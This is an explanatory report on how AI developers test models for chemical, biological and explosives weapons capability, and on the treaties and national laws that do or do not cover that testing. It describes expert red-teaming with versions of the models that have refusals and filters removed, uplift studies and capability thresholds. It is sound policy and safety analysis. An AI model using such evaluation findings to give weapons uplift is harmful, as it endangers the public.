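# Rules for AI in chemical, biological and explosives research, and why regulators miss much of the testing

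## What AI work with weapons-related science involves, and how models are tested

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test whether their models could help someone make a chemical, biological or explosive weapon. Scientists use many of the same models for ordinary research, since much of the chemistry and biology used to make weapons is also used to make medicines, vaccines and industrial explosives. The testing requires weapons experts, and in March 2026 two American developers were advertising for them.

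Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought a manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, as Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported on 17 March, following the BBC. The duties in Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* include designing tests of what a model can do in these fields, reviewing users' traffic for violations and responding quickly to dangerous queries. Applicants needed at least five years' experience in chemical-weapons or explosives defence, and some knowledge of dirty bombs, which use a conventional explosive to scatter radioactive material. According to the BBC article that MyJoyOnline republished, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was offering up to $455,000 a year for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, almost double Anthropic's offer.

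"There is no international treaty or other regulation for this type of work," Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents a BBC programme on AI, told the BBC. "All of this is happening out of sight." This reference tests both claims, and there is some early reason to doubt the one about regulation. Cyber Daily reported that OpenAI's post was open only to a "US person" as American export-control regulations define the term. Those regulations restrict the passing of certain technical information to foreigners, so OpenAI presumably expected the researcher to handle information that the law already controls. By July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for roles meant to prevent misuse, and criticised the absence of "a coherent regulatory regime", which is a weaker claim than Hare's and perhaps a more accurate one.

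### Research, tool-building and testing

"This type of work" could mean any of three activities. The first is using a general-purpose model, one that handles many kinds of task, for research. For example, a chemist might ask a chatbot to summarise the literature or explain why a reaction failed. The second is building a specialised design tool by training a model on scientific data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. The third is the work in the adverts. Anthropic's specialist runs dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, in this case with a chemical, biological or explosive weapon.

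All three activities can draw on the same chemistry. They differ in purpose and in what they produce: an experimental result, a model that other people may be able to run, or a record of how dangerous a model is and in which areas. The record is itself sensitive, which is one reason developers give for withholding it.

Policy documents group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN, a term that leaves out conventional explosives. The term a rule uses matters because a duty to test for CBRN risks does not, on its wording, require a test on explosives. The weapons treaties leave out conventional explosives in a similar way. A dirty bomb is partly a CBRN weapon and partly a conventional one, because it has a radiological payload and a conventional charge. Anthropic's March post put chemical weapons and explosives under one manager, and a separate post, *Policy Design Manager,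 Conventional Weapons* (2026), followed in August.

### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What it measures | Relative cost | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | What the model knows and can work out by itself | Lowest: software asks and marks | The developer, often with questions from an outside group |
| Expert probing ("red teaming") | What a specialist can draw out of the model, and how useful it is | Moderate: days of scarce people's time | The developer, with its own staff and hired specialists |
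| Uplift study | How much better people do with the model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine | High: many participants, plus experts to grade them | The developer or a research firm |
| Laboratory study | Whether the model's help survives contact with real equipment | Highest: a staffed laboratory for weeks | A research group with outside funding |

Question sets are easy to repeat on every version of a model, but they give an incomplete measure of what it can do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a public multiple-choice set on chemistry with security relevance. The models it compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. The report acknowledges that such a score shows knowledge relevant to chemical threats but does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make a weapon.

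Expert probing gets closer to that. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5.1. Specialists in biological and chemical defence had worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0, nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. Most of them used a version without the usual refusals and filters, because a refusal hides what a model can do. All the automated tests in the assessment concerned biology, so for chemistry Anthropic relied on its human panels. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result can depend on which experts are chosen. Developers also have to recruit such experts. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* post, for example, is for an expert in biological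 and chemical risks to lead these exercises.

An uplift study adds a comparison group to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), had 527 non-experts plan fictional attacks. One group had only the internet, another had an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. The design separates help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Each plan received four to six evaluations from experts who did not know whether a model had been used. The team called uplift material only if a gain was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared in both comparisons. Gupta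 and colleagues list the cost of expert grading among the study's limitations and suggest that AI systems might do a first pass.

Laboratory studies add the practical work that uplift studies of this sort leave out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. All could search the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and Sentinel Bio funded the study.

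Researchers seldom use any of these methods to test models on real weapons work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to guide, explains that a team might inadvertently break national-security law or the biological and chemical weapons treaties by carrying out or publishing a realistic study of weapons development. Testers therefore often use harmless substitutes, such as making a medicine or growing a low-risk bacterium. The treaties already influence how people design the tests, whatever they require of AI developers.

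### What models can do, and where the evidence is thin

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that general-purpose models could give detailed guidance on laboratory procedures, diagnose errors in them, and combine scattered public information into advice for a particular user. One study they cite found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several large developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice.

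Specialised design tools have advanced as well. Researchers have used a genome model to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. An earlier demonstration showed that a tool meant to make molecules less toxic could also make them more toxic. General-purpose models can now operate some of these tools for users, who therefore need less skill.

Bengio and colleagues were much less sure what this means in practice. A would-be attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and hands-on skill. Evaluators had paid less attention to chemistry than to biology. Developers published results in varying detail and withheld those they thought too sensitive. Most tests covered one tool at a time, although a real project might use several in sequence. Experts still disagreed about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the training.

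Two studies from the same month show how much the choice of test can affect the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored specialists on three of the four question sets that had specialist scores. In Hong's laboratory study, the advantage mostly disappeared. Only 5.2% of novices with models finished the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single model.

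The laboratory result does not prove that models have no effect. So few participants finished that, by the team's own calculation, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate put their success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the others, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The study used models from mid-2025. Its result is good evidence that question sets overstate what a beginner could do in a laboratory with those models, but poor evidence of what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

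Later findings are more worrying, though uneven. In Amazon's study, published in July, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases they sampled, but the chemical plans showed no material uplift over the internet. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, retested the model and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The study covered only the four CBRN categories, which exclude explosives.

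Anthropic's assessments use two thresholds. The first is whether a model could help people with basic technical training obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. The second is whether it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the first threshold and short of the second, but described the second finding as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5, a related model, outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

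The company reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September, citing the model's weak original ideas and errors that take expertise to catch. That finding relies heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, traced the newest automated test for the second threshold to a system card from May. Neither threshold covers conventional explosives.

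### Three cases and four questions

Whether a rule applies depends on who is doing what with which model, so it helps to fix some examples.

Case A is a large California company, similar to the employers in the March adverts, that is testing whether an unreleased general-purpose model can help with chemical weapons and explosives. The model is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its kind. The testers work on the company's own systems and use a version of the model without safeguards. Chemical weapons fall within the CBRN category, but explosives do not.

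In Case B, a university releases an open genome model. Anyone can download, run and alter the model, so after release the university cannot recall it or screen requests to it. Such releases are common. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

In Case C, a small firm runs a molecule generator in-house, for example to look for drug candidates. The firm doesn't sell or publish the tool, so neither a launch nor outside users, the usual triggers, prompt a safety review. The risk lies in the molecules the tool proposes and what the staff do with them.

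The same four questions apply to each case:

1. Does a rule cover the activity?
2. Does it cover this developer, given the developer's size and location and the model it has built?
3. Does a public authority see the test results?
4. Can that authority act on them, for example by delaying a release or ordering changes?

Hare's first claim is about the first two questions, and the claim that the work happens out of sight is about the third. The answers to these questions can differ within a single case. A ban on making chemical weapons may bind the firm in Case C without giving any official a reason to look at its software. The company in Case A might show its results to a government laboratory that has no power to hold the model back.

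## What the weapons treaties forbid, and the lack of one for explosives

Two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, but no comparable treaty exists for explosives. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Neither text mentions AI. In the BBC article on MyJoyOnline, Stephanie Hare's remark about missing rules covers both the companies' own work and "the use of AI with these types of weapons". Nearly every government has promised to prohibit making chemical or biological weapons, with or without AI, but the treaties hardly touch a company's tests of its own model.

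### Purpose, not a list

Under Article I of the biological treaty, states promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of kinds or in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", according to the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Whether an agent is allowed depends on why someone holds it and whether the type and quantity fit that purpose. Treaty lawyers call this purpose test the general purpose criterion. The article does not list forbidden organisms.

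The chemical treaty's definitions contain the same test. Article II, also in NTI's collection, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and again the types and quantities must be consistent with the purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. A dye works may therefore lawfully hold tonnes of a toxic chemical that would be a chemical weapon, even in a much smaller amount, if a group held it to poison people.

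The drafters chose a test of purpose partly because lists go out of date. Both treaties apply regardless of a substance's origin or how it was produced, so they cover a virus designed by a genome model and a poison that no chemist had made before. The biological treaty's review conferences, held about every five years, have reaffirmed that the test covers all future scientific developments, according to Wikipedia (2019).

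If a group picks a molecule from an AI generator, asks a chatbot how to make it, and produces some in order to hurt people, the substance is a chemical weapon as soon as it exists, even if no official list names it. The use of software doesn't change the legal result. A government that ran design software as part of a weapons programme would probably break the ban on development before anyone entered a laboratory, although neither treaty defines "develop". Hare's claim about the use of AI with these weapons is therefore wrong for chemistry and biology.

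### Why a model or a safety test falls outside

The bans cover physical things: agents, toxins, chemicals, munitions and certain equipment. An AI model is none of the first four, and it is not the kind of equipment the treaties describe. The biological treaty's equipment clause covers items designed to use an agent for hostile purposes or in armed conflict (copy held by Kenya's Ministry of Interior, 2024), and the chemical treaty's covers items specially designed for use with chemical munitions. Software that proposes molecules may help someone at a much earlier stage, but it does not deliver an agent or chemical.

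A predicted molecule is harder to classify, because it is a design for something that could be a weapon. But the purpose test requires a substance whose type and quantity an official can compare with a stated purpose, and a molecule that exists only in a computer file has no quantity. The file could be evidence of a weapons programme if other facts showed a hostile aim. Without them, it is the result of research, which the chemical treaty expressly permits and the biological treaty does not ban as such.

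A dangerous-capability test has an even better defence, since its purpose is to prevent harm. The legal position changes if the testers move from computer work to making physical materials. The chemical treaty allows the most dangerous chemicals on its lists only in limited amounts and for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This is how a realistic study of weapons development might breach the treaties by accident, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

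The treaties could arguably still cover AI models, because they forbid helping others to make weapons as well as making them. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, describes Article III as an undertaking not to "in any way assist, encourage or induce anyone" to manufacture or acquire biological weapons. The chemical treaty has a similar clause. If a government let a company release a model that the government knew would substantially help weapon-makers, another government could call that assistance. The texts set no standard of knowledge or intent that would rule this argument out. But it is a weak basis for regulating AI, because the same reasoning could also apply to textbooks, a public release is not aimed at anyone in particular, and the treaties don't define how much help is too much. Capability thresholds like those Anthropic uses would define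 that, but no treaty body has adopted any.

### States first, then people and firms

Only states can join the conventions, so a company cannot breach the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the state where it works can, for instance by failing to outlaw what the treaty forbids. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, to back the prohibition with criminal penalties, and to extend those penalties to its nationals abroad. Kiribati's statute, available on the Pacific legal database PacLII, copies the treaty's purpose test directly. Its list of purposes not prohibited begins with industrial, agricultural, research, medical and pharmaceutical ones.

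Article IV of the biological treaty is looser. UNODA summarises it as requiring states to take any national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons within their territory, jurisdiction or control. It does not mention criminal law, so governments have more room to decide what counts as enough.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from April 2004, applies to every UN member, including the few that have stayed out of the chemical and biological weapons conventions, because the Council passed it under the chapter of the UN Charter that allows binding decisions. Governments must have effective laws against people and groups making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons when acting without a state's lawful authority. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing. The resolution does not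 cover conventional explosives.

Resolution 1540 also requires controls on "related materials", and its definition of that term comes closer to covering AI than anything in the two conventions. It includes technology that someone could use to design a weapon, if an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A model therefore falls under this duty only if such an arrangement or list covers the model or the information in it. A committee of the Council collects governments' reports on what they have done, but it has no inspectors. National criminal and export laws determine how far these controls apply to a particular laboratory or developer.

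### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The chemical treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the biological treaty created no comparable body.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 193 | 189 |
| Standing body | The OPCW, with its own inspectors | A small support unit in Geneva, with no inspectors |
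| What members report | Compulsory declarations on weapons, listed chemicals and larger chemical plants | A yearly exchange of information, which many members do not complete |
| Routine inspections | Yes, at declared sites | None |
| If one member suspects another | It can request a challenge inspection | It can seek consultations or complain to the UN Security Council |
| Scientific advice | A Scientific Advisory Board | No permanent body |

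The OPCW organises its work around three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains, and the other two cover chemicals with progressively larger industrial uses. The schedules determine what a state must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit. The purpose test sets the limits of the ban, though people often confuse those limits with the schedules. A state must make its first declarations within 30 days of the treaty entering into force for it, according to *Information About the Convention*, a summary by NACWC, the Indian national authority. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals generally must be declared too.

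The design suits factories and stockpiles. The OPCW can also call on a network of designated laboratories to analyse samples independently. None of this gives an inspector a reason to visit an AI company, which has no tonnages to declare, or a small drug-discovery firm that makes a few grams of many different molecules. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists lone individuals and domestic settings among the ways chemical weapons could return. For those threats, the OPCW depends on its members' police and regulators.

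Opinions differ on how much it matters that the biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, calls this a fatal enforcement gap. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, accepts in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification. But he points out that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many had feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. That record mainly concerns governments, which have armies and reputations to consider. It is weaker evidence about individuals with a capable AI model, who were not a realistic concern for most of that period.

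### What the OPCW can ask of a company

The OPCW had been studying AI for some time before the job adverts attracted attention. CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* dates the OPCW's main study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to 3 March 2026 and the press release to 11 March, six days before Semafor's story about Anthropic. Fifteen specialists from the Scientific Advisory Board, universities and the technology and chemical industries produced the study. During their one-year mandate, they met in The Hague and Shanghai and heard 26 presentations.

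The group was most concerned about software that plans how to make a molecule and laboratories that customers can operate remotely. Together, these could let someone design and obtain a complex molecule without handling the ingredients or the equipment. Authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and apparatus would then see only part of the activity. This is a serious problem for the treaty because its checks all depend on physical materials. The group also expected signs of misuse to appear increasingly in how people use digital platforms, which the OPCW has no right to inspect.

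Three of its 16 recommendations directly concern the people who make or sell such tools. The OPCW's staff should keep a current list of vendors of AI synthesis tools, paying special attention to those that anyone can use without verification, and should try to make these companies aware of the risks. The organisation should form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals. It should also draw up indicators of AI misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could use. Ten other recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, its staff and training, or help for member states.

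The group also identified three measures that vendors might take: checking who users are before granting advanced access, screening for attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new specialists do something close to this testing. The group took the idea of testing largely from work on biological models and thought that something similar "may be relevant" to chemistry, a cautious basis for a standard. None of the 16 recommendations would have companies send their test results to the OPCW.

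The OPCW's wording reflects its legal position. Its staff can approach a company, explain the treaty and encourage good practice. They cannot require a test, see the results, examine a model or delay a release, because the organisation acts through its member states and its powers concern chemicals. A company that ignored the staff would break no treaty obligation. The recommendations are expert advice and do not bind the member states, although the states could go further. Under Article IX, one member can already ask another to clarify a matter that raises doubts about compliance, and nothing excludes a question about an AI developer. But the answer would come from the government, which might never have seen the company's tests.

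Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* describes the companies' weapons specialists as functionally doing the work of verification officers, except that they answer to a board and a chief executive instead of governments. It is right about accountability, but its comparison of the work is less convincing, because an OPCW inspector checks whether a state has told the truth about its chemicals, while a company's tester measures what a product can do. Transferring the testers to the OPCW would not give it a legal basis for testing products. Hare's claim that no treaty covers this type of work is therefore sound if she meant the testing, and so is her complaint that the testing happens out of sight, at least out of the OPCW's sight.

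### The talks on the biological treaty

Members of the biological treaty have been trying to repair its institutions. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 a review conference set up a working group on seven topics, including scientific developments, national implementation, and compliance and verification. The group was meant to finish in December 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that its session that month ended without a final report, and the members gave it three more weeks of meetings in 2026.

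Two of those weeks have passed, and by the end of the August session delegations had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft, according to the support unit's count reported by CBW Events. But the group works by consensus, so one delegation can block the whole report, and if the report fails, no state has to honour the paragraphs it accepted. In August some delegations declined to confirm in the formal meeting what they had agreed informally. The remaining disputes include the role of consensus in any new bodies, who may contribute money, and export controls. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a division over exports between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse transfers.

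According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, the tenth and last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. All the members then meet from 14 to 16 December, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

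The proposal most relevant to AI is a permanent mechanism for scientific advice. Its experts would serve in a personal capacity, and it could have temporary groups on particular subjects. It would report to members every year, with a compilation for each review conference. In a trial run in February 2024, IAP, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as such a body on the topic of AI. They concluded that the treaty needed continuous review of AI trends. The working group's chair opened the August session by pointing to recent reports of AI designing viruses not seen in nature. If members adopt the mechanism, governments will get better information about biological models, but nobody will gain authority over the people who build them.

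The draft on compliance, which is more modest, would create another working group, open to all members, to develop measures for checking compliance. By the end of August, negotiators had provisionally agreed on most of the text about what that group might discuss. But the day before the session closed, the diplomat leading this part of the talks still listed whether any arrangement could be legally binding as one of the difficulties. Even if the talks succeed completely in December, they would therefore lead to further talks about verification rather than to the appointment of inspectors.

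The United States appeared to offer something quicker, but little followed. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected. The US had opposed verification for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by an observer with 29 years' experience of the treaty's meetings, found that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no document explained it.

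American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The first discussion topic on the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, suggested using AI to help states complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to the blog The Trench, he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The Trench was openly sceptical from the start, but later events support its scepticism. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper submitted was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. On the first day, the US delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

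The offer also has a more basic limitation. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that an AI system could improve how members collect and compare information but "cannot create a verification regime that the convention has not yet agreed to". This seems right, because software can look for inconsistencies in declarations only if states have to make them, and someone must then have the right to visit the site to investigate. The American proposal would also use AI to check on states, without letting anyone check on AI developers.

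### Explosives

The chemical treaty does not cover explosives because it defines a toxic chemical as one that causes harm through chemical action on life processes, as a poison does. An explosive injures people by blast, heat and fragments. The treaty covers a bursting charge inside a chemical munition as part of the munition, but it does not cover an ordinary bomb. Politics also helps explain why no equivalent ban exists. Mines, quarries and building firms use explosives every day, and governments regard most conventional weapons as lawful to own, whereas a rule that allowed explosives only for peaceful purposes would outlaw every army's ammunition.

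The existing agreements on explosives are narrower. The 1991 Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives was a response to the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie. Its members must prevent the manufacture of plastic explosives without a detectable chemical marker, and must control or destroy old unmarked stocks. It does not restrict who may know how to make an explosive, and it exempts limited amounts for authorised research, development and testing from the marking rule.

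The 1997 International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings requires states to make it a crime to place or detonate a device in a public place, a government facility or a transport system with intent to kill or cause major destruction. It also covers attempts and complicity, so someone who knowingly used a chatbot to help a bomber could be an accomplice. The devices it covers include those that spread toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation, such as dirty bombs. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism goes further for radiological devices, making it an offence to build or possess one with intent to cause death or serious damage. The bombings convention mentions research only as something for states to encourage to improve the detection of explosives.

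Some arms-control treaties ban the development of particular explosive weapons. The main examples are the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but they cover only those devices, and the United States has joined neither. No treaty restricts information about high-yield explosives, requires developers to test whether a model can explain them, or gives an international body an interest in the result. Hare's remark is therefore almost entirely right about treaties, but her phrase "or other regulation" is less accurate, because national laws on explosives are extensive.

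In Case A, the treaties require the United States to stop the company's staff from making a chemical weapon, but they do not require the tests or give anyone the right to see the results. There is no equivalent ban for explosives. In Case B, the biological treaty does not cover the genome model unless someone builds or uses it to help make a weapon. In Case C, the purpose test applies to every toxic molecule the firm actually makes, listed or not, though an OPCW inspector would ordinarily have no reason to visit.

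## National laws on materials, information and laboratory research

The weapons treaties leave it to governments to pass their own laws, and most of the relevant ones are older than today's AI models. Each law starts to apply when someone does a particular thing, such as storing a listed pathogen, sending controlled technology abroad, accepting a federal grant or ordering synthetic DNA. A good deal of AI work involves none of these. Laws on information form a separate group, and it is much harder to say how they apply to a chatbot.

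### Possessing dangerous materials

Laboratories in the United States must register before they can hold a pathogen or toxin that is on the government's select agent list, and the FBI checks the staff who will have access. The rules also cover some genetic material that could produce a listed virus, but not a genetic sequence stored in a computer file. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for legislators, finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond this programme. Much of the remaining oversight consists of federal guidance and self-governance.

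US federal law separately makes it a crime to possess any biological agent or toxic chemical, listed or not, for a purpose that the biological and chemical weapons treaties do not allow. In Britain, a laboratory must notify the Home Office before it holds a listed pathogen or toxin, and the police can order it to improve its security. The EU has common rules to protect laboratory workers from infection but leaves most pathogen security to its member states.

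The United States ran a security programme for chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), from 2007 until its legal authority expired in July 2023. Officials had designated about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities as high-risk. Those sites had to meet 18 security standards, accept inspections and have their staff checked against the terrorist watchlist. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios (2023) reported.

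Congress had still not restored the programme when GAO, the federal audit office, published *Chemical Security* in September 2026. High-risk sites now decide for themselves what security they need. CISA, the responsible agency, told GAO that it could no longer identify these sites, make them assess their own security or take enforcement action. Its active staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. About 500,000 people were under continuous vetting when the programme ended. GAO recommended that CISA at least offer vetting to sites that want it, but CISA did not agree.

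Even at full strength, CFATS would have had little to do with AI. It selected facilities mainly by the quantity and concentration of the chemicals they held, so an office full of servers would not have qualified, and a small drug-discovery laboratory probably would not have either.

Explosives laws also regulate materials. In the United States, a person generally needs a federal licence or permit to deal in, receive or transport finished explosives. The EU and the UK also regulate precursors, the ordinary chemicals from which people can make explosives. Under a 2019 EU regulation, members of the public may not buy or possess certain precursors above set concentrations unless their country issues them a licence. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Britain's Poisons Act has similar rules, and the Home Office issues the licences. The United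 States has no general federal precursor licence for the public. None of these laws restricts computer tests of an AI model's ability to answer questions about explosives.

### Sending technology abroad

Export controls apply when listed goods, software or technical information leave the country. In American law they also apply when someone passes controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. This rule probably explains the "US person" condition in OpenAI's advert. The company in Case A may therefore need a licence before it gives some foreign employees access to certain test material.

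Many of the chemical and biological entries on the American list come from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which 42 countries and the EU coordinate their export controls. Its lists cover precursor chemicals, pathogens, toxins, production equipment and some related technology and software. They have no legal force until members write them into national law. Technology on lists of this kind can also count as "related materials" under Resolution 1540.

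The software entries on export-control lists are narrow. One that the United States added in 2021 covers software for certain DNA-synthesis machines, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A genome model that only outputs a sequence does not obviously fit, and no entry covers chatbots as a class. Controlled "technology" means information specific to developing, producing or using a listed item, so whether a model's answer is controlled usually depends on its content. A general explanation of toxicology is not controlled, but detailed production know-how for a listed chemical might be, even if a model wrote it.

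The Commerce Department's export rules generally exempt information and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, as well as the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. The rules can therefore restrict a company that shares a model with one foreign partner more than they restrict a university that releases one publicly. A catch-all rule requires a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knows that they will go into a chemical or biological weapon, but a university that releases a model to strangers seldom has that knowledge.

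In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights, or numerical parameters, of the most capable closed AI models. Open models would have been exempt. The department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

Lists have another weakness. Export controls have concentrated on named products instead of the risks of the process that makes them, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. A list works tolerably well when dangerous substances are few and change slowly, but much less well for molecule generators, because many of the molecules they propose have no name.

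### Taking public money

The US government has more influence over laboratories it funds. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, suspended federal funding for research that might amount to "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, set the lasting rules. It replaces a list-based policy from 2024 with definitions based on what an experiment might produce.

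Federal agencies may no longer fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project only has the potential to become such research, an independent body must review it and recommend whether to fund it. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal meets either definition, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no concern. A researcher who discovers during a project that the work may now meet one of these definitions must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violations can end current grants and bar the recipient from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Recipients must accept that compliance is material to payment, which exposes them to claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

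The policy deals with AI only briefly. It applies when computer work leads to a plan to create or modify a dangerous agent. But it does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including building models or using them to design new forms of biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. That means research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or individual. An American university may therefore use a federal grant to build a model that designs viruses, and the prohibition applies only once the university proposes to make a virus that meets the definition. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy gives the group no power over them.

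Institutions must also avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security. This arguably covers a capable genome model, but the policy has no test for deciding when it would, so a university lawyer would have little basis for a decision.

The larger gap is in the oversight of privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must report relevant privately funded work to its main funding agency once a year. An institution without such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent checks, although failing to do so may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research would require legislation. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American human-pathogen research receives no federal funding.

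The system is not yet complete. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in place until they do and the reviewers are ready. The policy leaves out most chemistry because it defines biological agents to include toxins from living things but not synthetic poisons.

### Buying synthetic DNA

A biological design on a computer becomes physical when someone makes its DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist suppliers. In gene-synthesis screening, the supplier checks both the sequence and the customer before filling the order. Large suppliers have done this voluntarily for years through an industry consortium. Governments are now deciding whether to require it, but none of the three jurisdictions covered here has a general requirement in force yet.

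On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, 15 months after the deadline in Executive Order 14292. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA sequence), check who the customer is, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

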